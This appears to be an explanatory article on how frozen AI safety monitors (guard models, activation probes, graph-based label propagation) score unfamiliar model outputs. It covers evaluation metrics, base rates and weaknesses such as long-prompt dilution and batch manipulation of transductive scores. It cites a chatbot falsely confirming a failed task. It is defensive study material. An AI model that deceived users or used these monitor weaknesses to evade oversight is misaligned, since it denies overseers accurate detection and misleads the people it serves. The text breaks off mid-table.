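# How trained monitors score unseen model outputs without retraining

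## Monitors, scores and unfamiliar outputs

A monitor is a program that reads what an AI model has written, or the internal activity that produced it, and returns a score, which is a number that should rise with the chance that the output is unsafe, false or otherwise unwanted. Companies run monitors alongside their chatbots because training a model to refuse harmful requests still fails too often to be the only safeguard. Most monitors are built with machine learning. Developers label examples of good and bad outputs, then adjust the monitor's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores separate the two groups. They usually leave the weights unchanged after that, and a monitor with fixed weights is called a frozen monitor.

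The outputs a monitor scores keep changing as users raise new subjects, models develop new faults, and companies replace the models. An output that comes from a different source or pattern than the monitor's training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). A frozen monitor will still score it because the arithmetic runs on any input of the right shape, just as a spam filter trained on English will score an email in Finnish, but the score may not be meaningful.

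### From an answer to an alarm

Some deceptive answers are easy for a monitor to miss. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot to put "buy groceries" on a to-do list. The chatbot calls an outside program to do it and the call fails, but the chatbot tells the user that the task is on the list.

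One kind of monitor, the guard model, works from the text of the exchange. It is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to judge whether a conversation is safe, and its score is typically the probability that the conversation is unsafe. Another kind, the probe, is a small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Google's model. Gemini splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each. The probe takes those lists from one layer in the middle of the model and reduces them to a single score, which the system compares with a fixed threshold. The probes in the paper score users' prompts rather than the model's answers, but the steps are the same for both.

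Suppose the to-do answer scores 0.03 and the threshold is 0.60. The system raises no alarm, and the user never learns of the failed call. If the score were 0.75, the system could block the answer, send it to a slower and better monitor, or queue it for a person to read. Whether the system raises an alarm depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls, and a score of 0.03 need not mean a 3% chance of harm.

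Some monitors score an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe produces a new score at every token and smooths it over the preceding tokens, so that one odd word does not stop a harmless reply.

### Activations, attention and graphs

The lists of numbers inside the model are its activations. Each layer updates the list for a token and passes it to the next layer, and by the middle layers the list reflects much about the passage so far as well as the word itself. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. This adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations when it writes.

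Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. When the chatbot writes that the task is on the list, attention determines how much the earlier error message contributes to that sentence. A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Probes can also use attention to learn which tokens should count most towards the score.

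A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Attention gives a graph directly, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as the strengths of the edges. A graph can also extend beyond a single answer, with whole outputs as nodes and edges between similar ones, or with AI agents as nodes and their messages as edges. A graph neural network is a model that represents each node as a set of numbers and updates them by combining them with the numbers of neighbouring nodes, a step called message passing. After a few rounds, a node's numbers depend on its surroundings as well as on itself. A last step turns the numbers into a score for the node or for the whole graph.

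### Grading a monitor

The most common grade for a monitor is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random bad output scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random bad output and S⁻ is the score of a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but rather poor at predicting how a monitor will perform once deployed.

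An operator has to pick a threshold and can tolerate only so many false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate reflects that limit. To measure recall at 1% false positives, evaluators set the threshold so that only 1% of a stated set of harmless outputs score above it, then calculate the share of bad outputs that also score above it. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, instead report the miss rate, which is one minus recall.

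A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose every bad output scores higher than 92% of harmless ones and lower than the remaining 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless outputs sits above every bad one, so the monitor catches none of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. One monitor, for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of its targets with a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. Another, for agents hijacked by planted instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases under the same limit. The comparison is slightly unfair to the second monitor, because its AUROC was computed on single runs and its recall on groups of up to ten runs of the same task. In a further, exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor specifically for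 low false-alarm rates. Its recall under a 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% while its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so choosing by AUROC would have meant keeping the monitor with lower recall.

Measured recall also depends on the harmless outputs used to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues used safe conversations from the same source as their training data. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. The same threshold may flag a far larger share of other traffic. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% produced false alarm rates between 18.7% and 20%.

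The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### A million conversations

Bad outputs are rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and a monitor has 40% recall at a 1% false positive rate. It catches 40 of the bad conversations but also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms, or about 250 for every catch. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find the 40, and would not see the 60 that the monitor missed. A recall of 40% is realistic for unfamiliar outputs. Feng and colleagues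 tested a guard model on MOOD, their benchmark of failures absent from the model's training data, and its recall averaged 39%.

The general rule uses the base rate π, the share of outputs that are bad. The precision of a monitor, meaning the share of its alarms that are real, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

In the example this comes to 0.4%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applied the formula to detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. The kind of harmless session mattered about as much as the rarity of attacks. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard cases chosen to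 resemble attacks. The paper also audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of their test samples, so the problem could hardly show in their results.

Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless conversations are flagged cuts false alarms in the million conversations from 10,000 to about 1,000, but recall will usually drop below 40%. Operators can also chain monitors. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first-stage probe that Cunningham and colleagues built passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On a million exchanges, that is 55,000 passed to the classifier and 500 flagged. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses a little computation and bothers nobody.

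Real traffic adds another difficulty because nobody knows how many bad outputs it contains. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic in which the model Claude assesses each conversation it has just had and assigns it a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. This recall figure is relative to the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

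### Four ways to be unfamiliar

An output can be unfamiliar because its topic or format is new. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of program code. The training data had included similar requests, but not such long inputs. An agent that uses a new tool poses a similar problem. Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested replace the name of any unknown tool with a single placeholder. The placeholder never occurred in training, so the detector's response to it is more or less arbitrary. A new format does not imply harm; for example, a polite and accurate answer in Swahili is unfamiliar to a monitor trained on English.

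A known behaviour can also appear in new wording. For another test, Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite known attack requests as stories, with the request as a natural part of the plot. A chatbot that complies gives the same dangerous help, perhaps as dialogue between two characters. A monitor that learned to recognise the help itself should still react, but one that learned the vocabulary of blunt requests may not.

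The to-do list answer is a new kind of misbehaviour. In Feng and colleagues' training data, calls to outside programs always succeeded, and the conversations containing them were labelled "safe". A guard model can fit those examples by learning that such calls are harmless. The data had no lies about failed calls labelled as bad, so the monitor can catch such a lie only if something it learned about other faults also applies to it.

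Finally, the output may come from a changed model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect personal information in text from the activations of two small open models, fine-tuned the models (trained them further on new examples), and ran the old probes on the new activations. The test texts were the same, but the activations, which were the probes' only input, had changed. A guard model reads the text itself, so its input would have been the same as before. This kind of unfamiliarity is easy to overlook because a person reading the transcripts cannot see it. It must be common, because developers often train such monitors once and keep them fixed while they update the underlying model, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

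### What "without retraining" means

Retraining changes a monitor's learned weights, and a monitor whose weights don't change is frozen. A frozen monitor can still give the same output different scores. Inductive scoring applies the learned rule to each output alone, but transductive scoring scores a batch of outputs together, so each score may depend on the rest of the batch. Operators can also change much else around a frozen monitor, so a claim that it handles new outputs "without retraining" is not very informative unless readers know which of these smaller changes it relied on.

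The smallest change is to move the threshold. This trades misses against false alarms without changing the ranking of outputs, and so without changing the AUROC. It can be worth doing: one detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions when every tool was new, and resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions cut that to between 22% and 31%. But the same reset left a different detector catching only 12% to 27% of attacks, on the assumption that attacks made up 2% of sessions.

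Some monitors score an output by its distance from a store of known outputs, or from a statistical summary of them. An operator can add examples to the store without changing any network's weights. In tests by Feng and colleagues, one such monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, but only 7.6% with 20 Swahili examples in the store. This fix takes little work, but it makes Swahili familiar to the monitor only after someone has noticed the Swahili, checked that it is harmless and added it.

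The operator of a prompted guard model can rewrite its instruction, for instance by adding a sentence that describes a newly discovered fault. This gives the monitor new information about the fault without changing its weights. A rewrite may not help, though. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other wordings of their detection prompt and saw no significant improvement.

Repairs after a model update are harder to classify. Duan separates retraining a probe on new labelled examples from realignment, which corrects for the shift in the updated model's activations so that the old probe can work on them again. Realignment needs no labels and doesn't change the probe's weights, but it does fit something new to data from the updated model, so it counts as a lesser change rather than as leaving the monitor unchanged.

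## Inductive and transductive scoring

Suppose an operator has some labelled outputs, marked 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and a batch of new outputs without labels. An inductive method chooses a function f that gives a score to every possible output, including those nobody has written yet. A transductive method takes the labelled outputs and the batch together and returns scores for that batch alone. With L for the labelled outputs and U for the batch, an output x gets

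inductive score = f(x), where f does not depend on U

transductive score = g(x; L, U)

Changing the other outputs in U can change g(x; L, U) but not f(x). In *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) distinguish inductive methods, which produce a prediction function over the whole input space, from transductive methods, which produce predictions only for the test points. An ordinary probe is inductive because it always gives the same activations the same score.

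### Vapnik's reason for preferring transduction

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, pioneered transductive inference in the 1970s. He argued that people trying to solve a problem should not first solve a more general one. An operator with 500 outputs to sort needs only 500 scores, but a function over all possible outputs also scores countless outputs that no model will ever produce.

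In a chapter of the book that Chapelle and colleagues edited, Vapnik treats functions as equivalent if they give identical answers on every output in hand, labelled or not. This reduces an infinite set of candidate rules to a finite set of possible labellings, with at most eight for three new outputs and two labels. The method can then choose, for instance, the labelling that fits the known labels and leaves the widest gap between the two classes across both old and new outputs. Vapnik also gives bounds on the number of errors on the new outputs.

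The same book ends with an invented dialogue based on real arguments among the editors, Vapnik and others. One speaker objects that any transductive method already contains an inductive one. Adding each possible output separately to the labelled data, as a batch of one, and recording the answer gives a function over all outputs, so the transductive problem can hardly be easier than the inductive one. Another speaker replies that this argument fails once the batch holds two outputs, because the answer for one may depend on the other. The first speaker's second objection seems harder to answer. As a batch grows to cover every possible output, transduction becomes induction, so by Vapnik's reasoning it should get harder, even though each added output brings more information.

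Transductive methods sometimes beat inductive ones trained on the same labels. They may gain from answering a narrower question, as Vapnik held, or simply from seeing more data, since the batch shows where outputs cluster. The editors found ample evidence for the second explanation and knew of no results that singled out the first. Their own benchmark showed no systematic advantage for transductive methods. The second explanation matters for monitors because an inductive method can also learn from unlabelled outputs, provided it does so before its weights are frozen.

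Vapnik illustrates transduction with a machine that reads a handwritten postcode. Because the same person wrote all the digits, reading them together is easier than reading each alone. In another example, from the 1970s, Vapnik and a colleague used records from one clinic to classify patients at a different clinic. He reports that transduction improved the results significantly, but gives no figures in the chapter. A monitor scoring outputs from a new source is in a similar position. A batch from one user or one AI agent may share habits, as the digits do, but a batch from thousands of unrelated users will share much less.

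### Label propagation

*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) introduced a transductive method that later authors call label propagation. It works on a graph whose nodes are the labelled and unlabelled examples. The more similar two examples are, the greater the weight of the edge between them. For model outputs, the edges might join texts with similar activations.

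Labelled nodes keep their scores of 1 or 0. The unlabelled nodes take whatever scores make this sum as small as possible:

E(f) = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j))²

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, and f(i) is the score of node i. A heavy edge between two very different scores adds a lot to the sum, so similar outputs end up with similar scores. At the minimum, the score of every unlabelled node is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

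f(j) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f(i) / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

A computer can find these scores by repeatedly replacing each one with its neighbours' average until the scores stop changing, or by solving all the equations at once. Zhu and colleagues show that a connected graph has exactly one solution. They also describe the solution in terms of a random walk, in which a walker starts at an unlabelled node and keeps choosing edges at random, in proportion to their weights. The node's score is the chance that the walker reaches an unsafe labelled node before a safe one.

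Take a chain of four outputs with all edge weights equal to 1:

A — x — y — B

A is a known unsafe output with score 1, B is a known safe output with score 0, and x and y are new. Each new output takes the average of its two neighbours:

x = (1 + y) / 2

y = (x + 0) / 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 2/3, so y = 1/3. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor flags x.

Now a further output z arrives, similar to both x and B, and the graph gains an edge from z to each of them. The equations become

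x = (1 + y + z) / 3

y = (x + 0) / 2

z = (x + 0) / 2

The solution is x = 1/2, y = 1/4 and z = 1/4. The monitor no longer flags x, although neither the text of x nor any label has changed. In the random walk, z adds another route from x to the safe output.

An extra output can also raise the score. If z resembled A and x instead, the score of x would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. Transduction is meant to use outputs like z as evidence about the region of the graph where x lies, but this also lets other people change the score. If m outputs like the first z arrive instead of one, the score of x becomes 2/(m + 3), so seven of them lower it to 0.2. A user who wanted to hide x could send harmless messages that resemble it.

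Zhu and colleagues also found that, on real data, a plain threshold of ½ tends to put far too many examples in one class. Their remedy compares a node's share of the batch's total unsafe score with its share of the total safe score, after weighting each share by how common the operator expects that class to be. This makes each decision depend on the batch in another way. Once z has arrived, x has half of the unsafe total (½ out of 1) and a quarter of the safe total (½ out of 2). The rule therefore labels x unsafe if the operator expects equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs, but safe if the operator expects 1% to be unsafe. The label can thus depend on a percentage that nobody knows for a new kind of misbehaviour.

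### Keeping the old scores

An operator who doesn't want x to move can solve the graph once and then leave the old scores alone. Another chapter in the book by Chapelle and colleagues, by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, gives the formula for a new output z:

f(z) = Σⱼ w(z, j) f(j) / (Σⱼ w(z, j) + ε)

The sum runs over the stored outputs, and ε is a small number that keeps the arithmetic stable. In the example, with ε set to zero, z's score is the average of x's score of 2/3 and B's score of 0, which is 1/3. Solving the whole graph again gave z a score of 1/4. The old scores stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the monitor still flags x.

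An out-of-sample extension turns a transductive method into an inductive one by using the stored outputs and their scores as a fixed function for scoring new outputs. If the edges join each output to its k nearest neighbours with equal weight, this function is nearest-neighbour classification, except that it uses earlier estimates for unlabelled outputs as if they were known labels. Any mistake in those estimates stays in the store and affects the score of every later output nearby. If the operator adds each new output to the store after scoring it, later scores will depend on the order in which outputs arrive.

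When z resembles nothing in the store, all its edge weights are close to zero, so ε dominates the denominator and the score falls towards zero. Bengio and colleagues label their classes −1 and +1, so a score of zero means undecided. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero would mean safe, and an operator who copied the formula without adjusting for this would score the least familiar outputs as the safest.

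### Learning a function of the node's features

Label propagation stores one number per node. Other graph methods store a longer list of numbers for each node, called an embedding, and feed it to a classifier. If training adjusts each node's embedding separately, the result is a lookup table with no row for a new node, so the operator has to run more training to add one. A method can avoid this by learning a function that computes the embedding from the node's features, such as the words of a document.

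*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) presents transductive and inductive versions of one system, Planetoid. Both versions learn to predict the labels of the labelled nodes and to predict, from a node's embedding, which other nodes lie near it in the graph. The transductive version learns each node's embedding directly, so the test nodes must be in the graph during training, without their labels. The inductive version computes the embedding from the node's features through neural network layers, so after training it can classify a new document from its features alone, without knowing what the document links to.

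Three of the five datasets, Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed, consist of scientific papers joined by citations, with 20 labelled papers per class and 1,000 test papers. Another, NELL, consists of entities from a knowledge base, divided into 210 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes, for comparison, a classifier that never used the graph.

| Dataset | Features only | Planetoid, inductive | Planetoid, transductive |
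|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 57.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Cora | 57.4 | 61.2 | 75.7 |
| Pubmed | 69.8 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| NELL, 10% labelled | 62.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 |
| NELL, 0.1% labelled | 21.7 | 45.4 | 61.9 |

The transductive version performs much better than the inductive version on Cora and NELL, and slightly worse on Citeseer and Pubmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that computing embeddings from the features helps when the features carry the right information and hurts when they rule out the best embeddings. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the test nodes during training, because the transductive version also had those nodes' links, which the inductive version lacked.

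Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, kept the links. Their system, GraphSAGE, is a graph neural network that starts from each node's own features. In each round it draws a random sample of neighbours, merges their vectors (for example by averaging them), places the result next to the node's own vector, and multiplies the pair by a matrix of learned weights:

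hᵥ ← σ(W · [hᵥ, merge(hᵤ for sampled neighbours u)])

Here hᵥ is the current vector of node v, W is the weight matrix for that round, and σ is a fixed function that sets negative numbers to zero. Two rounds were enough in their tests, so each result drew on nodes up to two steps away. All nodes share the same weights, which lets one trained network run on a graph of any size or shape (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

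One test used 232,965 Reddit posts, and the task was to name the community each post came from. Hamilton and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on posts from the first 20 days of a month and tested it on the rest. Its best version scored 0.954 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a classifier that used only the posts' features scored 0.585. DeepWalk, a method that learns a separate embedding for every node, needed further training to embed the new posts, which made it 100 to 500 times slower than GraphSAGE at test time.

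The Reddit result slightly overstates how well the method would work for live monitoring. Two posts had an edge if the same user had commented on both, and the average post had 492 edges. A new post has no comments and therefore no edges. A monitor that must score an answer before the user sees it has much the same problem, unless its edges come from something available immediately, such as similarity of wording.

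### Two meanings of "inductive"

Graph researchers call GraphSAGE inductive because it accepts nodes that were missing from its training graph. A node's score may still depend on which other nodes are present. Suppose a frozen network scores each output as half its own raw score plus half the average of its neighbours' raw scores. Output x has a raw score of 0.8, and its neighbours have 1.0 and 0.4, so its final score is 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75. Adding a third neighbour with a raw score of 0.1 lowers the neighbours' average from 0.7 to 0.5 and x's final score to 0.65, even though the network's only two weights are still one half each.

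*Machine Learning on Graphs* (Chami, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, defines a setting as transductive if training covers all the nodes, typically in one fixed graph, and inductive if the model has to handle new nodes, edges or whole graphs. The survey adds that most inductive methods need node features because they have nothing else to compute a new embedding from. It also calls the split "an incomplete lens", because later theory showed that models once thought to suit only one setting can work in both.

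Document retrieval uses "inductive" in yet another sense, for tasks whose training and test documents do not overlap. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) warn in *CaseLink*, which presents a system for finding earlier court cases relevant to a new one, that "inductive" and "transductive" mean different things in retrieval and in graph learning. Their system is inductive in the retrieval sense. At test time, however, it builds a new graph from all the test cases, linking those with similar wording, and a graph neural network updates each case's vector from its neighbours. A case's result can therefore depend on which other cases are in the pool, even though the paper's subtitle calls the method "inductive".

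An operator can avoid confusing inductive and transductive scoring by checking separately whether fitting uses the new outputs, whether any weights change when they arrive, and whether one new output's score depends on which others are present.

| Method | New outputs take part in fitting | Weights change for new outputs | Score depends on other new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | No | No | No |
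| Label propagation, solved again for each batch | Yes | It has none, but every score is recomputed | Yes |
| Label propagation with old scores kept and a fixed store | No | No | No |
| Planetoid, transductive version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planetoid, inductive version | No | No | No |
| GraphSAGE | No | No | Yes, if edges join them |

GraphSAGE can score unseen outputs without retraining because its weights are frozen. Its scores are still transductive, since each one can depend on the other outputs in the batch. One can check any monitor for this dependence by scoring the same output alone and in a batch, then comparing the two scores.

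Whether an output raises an alarm can depend on other outputs even when its score does not. When Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset a detector's threshold, the sessions' scores stayed the same, but each session had some influence on which others raised an alarm. Similarly, if reviewers read the 50 highest-scoring outputs each day, an output may miss the list on days with more high-scoring outputs. Vapnik uses the term "selective inference" for picking the most likely few from a set of candidates. He considers it less demanding than transduction because it doesn't require labelling the borderline cases.

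### Running each kind of monitor

An inductive monitor can score an answer as soon as it is complete, or at every token while the chatbot is still writing. A transductive monitor has to collect a batch first. At ten outputs a second, a batch of 6,000 takes ten minutes to fill, so the first users will have read their answers long before the scores arrive. The operator could instead connect each new output to past ones and solve the graph again every time, which removes the wait for other outputs but takes far more computation. Transductive scoring therefore fits best where nobody needs the scores immediately, such as an overnight search through the day's conversations for cases to review.

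An ordinary probe needs the same amount of computation for every output, however many came before. Solving the label propagation equations directly takes computation that grows roughly with the cube of the number of unlabelled outputs, so a batch ten times larger needs about a thousand times as much. Repeated averaging needs much less when each output has only a few edges. The out-of-sample formula needs one pass through the store for each new output. GraphSAGE limits its computation by sampling a fixed number of neighbours, so a node with thousands of edges takes no longer than one with a few dozen.

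If a user appeals against a block, the operator should be able to reproduce the score and show how it came about. For an inductive monitor, the output and a copy of the weights are enough. For label propagation, the operator also needs the whole batch and the graph as they were at the time, because scoring x after z has arrived gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. GraphSAGE also requires a record of its random samples, because otherwise the same node in the same graph may get a slightly different score on each run.

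Test results for transductive scoring are also harder to carry over to real use. A fixed function has the same recall and false-positive rate however rare bad outputs are, provided that the outputs within each class stay the same. With transductive scoring, the mix of outputs in the batch affects the scores. If half the outputs in a test batch are bad, each bad output has plenty of bad neighbours to raise its score. In real traffic, where perhaps one output in 10,000 is bad, the same output may have only harmless neighbours. To predict performance in use, evaluators would need test batches of about the same size and mix as the real ones, and few test sets contain enough harmless outputs for that.

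Privacy also favours inductive scoring. A probe can score a conversation and keep nothing. Transductive methods need many conversations together in one place, and a store of past outputs keeps some of them indefinitely. A company that promises to keep its business customers' data separate could hardly put two customers' conversations in one graph. Even if it stored only activations, one customer's outputs would affect another's scores, and a customer who could see the scores might learn something about the other's traffic.

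In return, transduction can use unlabelled data from the situation in which the monitor has to work. For example, a chatbot might begin to give many users false confirmations about their to-do lists. If these lies form a separate cluster in the graph, a reviewer can label one of them, and label propagation will raise the scores of the rest the next time it runs, without any training. An inductive monitor would need a new round of training, or at least a new entry in its store, to use that label.

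All this depends on similar outputs having similar labels. Chapelle and colleagues warn that unlabelled data can make predictions worse when the clusters do not match the classes. This could easily happen with the to-do lies. They are worded almost the same as thousands of honest confirmations, so a graph built on wording would connect each lie to many truthful answers and pull its score down towards theirs. A graph built on activations might separate them if the model's activations differ when its statement is false.

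### Learning from unlabelled outputs, then freezing

A monitor can learn from unlabelled outputs during training and still score each new output alone. The idea dates back at least to self-training in the 1960s, in which a classifier labels some unlabelled examples, trains on its own labels, and repeats. The inductive version of Planetoid is a later example. Using unlabelled data raised its accuracy on Pubmed from 69.8% with features alone to 77.2%, and more than doubled its accuracy on NELL with 0.1% of entities labelled. Hamilton and colleagues note that this version uses the graph only in training. Once trained, it is as quick and repeatable as any other frozen classifier.

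Training on unlabelled outputs helps a monitor only with patterns present in the outputs collected before its weights are frozen. A monitor can learn from unlabelled outputs collected in March how that month's outputs cluster, but those outputs contain no examples of a fault that first appears in June. The operator can collect more outputs and train again, but must then keep the old weights to explain old scores.

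The order can also be reversed, so that a frozen monitor scores each output first and a graph adjusts the scores afterwards. Zhu and colleagues do this by attaching an extra labelled node to every unlabelled one, with the classifier's score as its label and a fixed weight relative to the ordinary neighbours. Suppose the classifier's scores are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y and z, and the extra node counts for half. In the chain without z, x then gets 0.76. When z is added, x falls to 0.69 and stays above the threshold of 0.6, whereas label propagation alone lowered it to 0.5. With enough copies of z, x would still drop below 0.6, but never below about 0.54, while without the classifier it would approach zero.

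## Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

A probe is the simplest inductive monitor in common use. Whether it can score a kind of misbehaviour it wasn't trained on depends on what it learned from its training examples.

### The linear probe

Let h be the activations for one token at one layer, w an equally long list of learned weights, and b a learned constant. A linear probe computes

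p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the weighted sum w·h + b is 1.5 and the score is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. The sigmoid function σ is increasing, so ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by weighted sum.

The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far an output lies along it. Changing b shifts all the sums by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so AUROC depends only on w. A probe that ranks outputs perfectly can still have very low recall if b or the threshold is badly set. Several of the results below are hard to interpret because they don't separate a poor direction from a badly set b or threshold.

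### From tokens to a whole text

A text has many tokens, and the probe has to pool them into one score. Write sₜ for w·hₜ, the raw score of token t, and T for the number of tokens. The usual choices are

mean: (1/T) Σ sₜ

attention: Σ aₜ sₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ)

maximum: the largest sₜ

In the attention version, q is a second learned direction that decides how much each token counts.

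Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten dangerous ones that score 4, while the rest score −1. The mean score is −0.95, almost the same as for a text with no dangerous tokens. The maximum is 4. If the attention probe gives each dangerous token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, its score is about 2.0. But if the same ten tokens appear in a text of 900,000, the attention score falls to −0.99, because there are so many ordinary tokens that their combined weight is far greater.

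Using the maximum token score has the opposite weakness, since longer texts have more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always would. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and use the highest average, so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm but a dangerous sentence still does.

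### One direction for one behaviour

A probe can transfer to new contexts if the model uses the same direction in activation space for a behaviour wherever it occurs. This applies the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many high-level concepts each correspond to one such direction. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the prevailing view but also points to growing evidence that some concepts lack such a simple structure.

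To see what the hypothesis buys, write an output's activations as

h = y u + r

where y is +1 for a bad output and −1 for a harmless one, u is the direction for the behaviour, and r is everything else, such as topic, length and tone. The gap between the average score of bad outputs and that of harmless ones is then

2(w·u) + w·(average r of bad outputs − average r of harmless outputs)

In the training data, either term can produce a wide gap, and nothing in the training procedure favors one over the other. On new data, the first term stays the same if the hypothesis holds, but the second can shrink, vanish or change sign. So even if a perfectly general direction u exists, the probe transfers only if training has found it.

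### Probes that transferred

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give some of the best evidence that training can find it. They wanted to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to generate situations and then messages for each, varying tone, length, language and style. They removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word counter could classify from a few telling words. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

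The test data came from six other collections, including medical transcripts, doctor-patient dialogues, and attempts to make chatbots misbehave. People had written most of it. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models that read the text, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the computation. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens worked best, while a probe on only the last token consistently did badly.

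The result is weaker at the low false-positive rates that operators need. With 1% false positives, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, the probes may have partly learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels. The probes also detect high-stakes situations, which need not involve misbehaviour (a careful answer to a medical question, for example), so the figure doesn't carry over to probes for lying or sabotage.

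Hand-written tests turned up errors too. The probe wrongly flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". It also failed to flag prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Claude models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, and the researchers disguised many of them with ciphers, foreign languages and known tricks. The test added disguises that were not used in training and about 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful answer from a model. The researchers measured performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

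Two kinds of probe did well. One keeps a running average of the token scores and uses its maximum. The other appends a question about whether the prompt seeks harmful biological information and reads the activations at the end of that question. Both performed at a level between two dedicated classifiers that need about 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier in the comparison, which needs 0.6%.

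In the same experiments, some of the classifiers reused the main model and retrained only its last layers. They had a clearly higher loss than fully trained classifiers on held-out data similar to the training data, but did just as well on the unfamiliar prompts. A developer who chose monitors by the usual validation loss would have rejected them. These results don't cover attackers who adapt to the probe, because the human attackers in the study were working against other systems.

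### Short training texts, very long prompts

Google's Gemini probes were trained on short prompts but also had to detect attack requests buried in long program code. Kramár and colleagues kept the short attacks under 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
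| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
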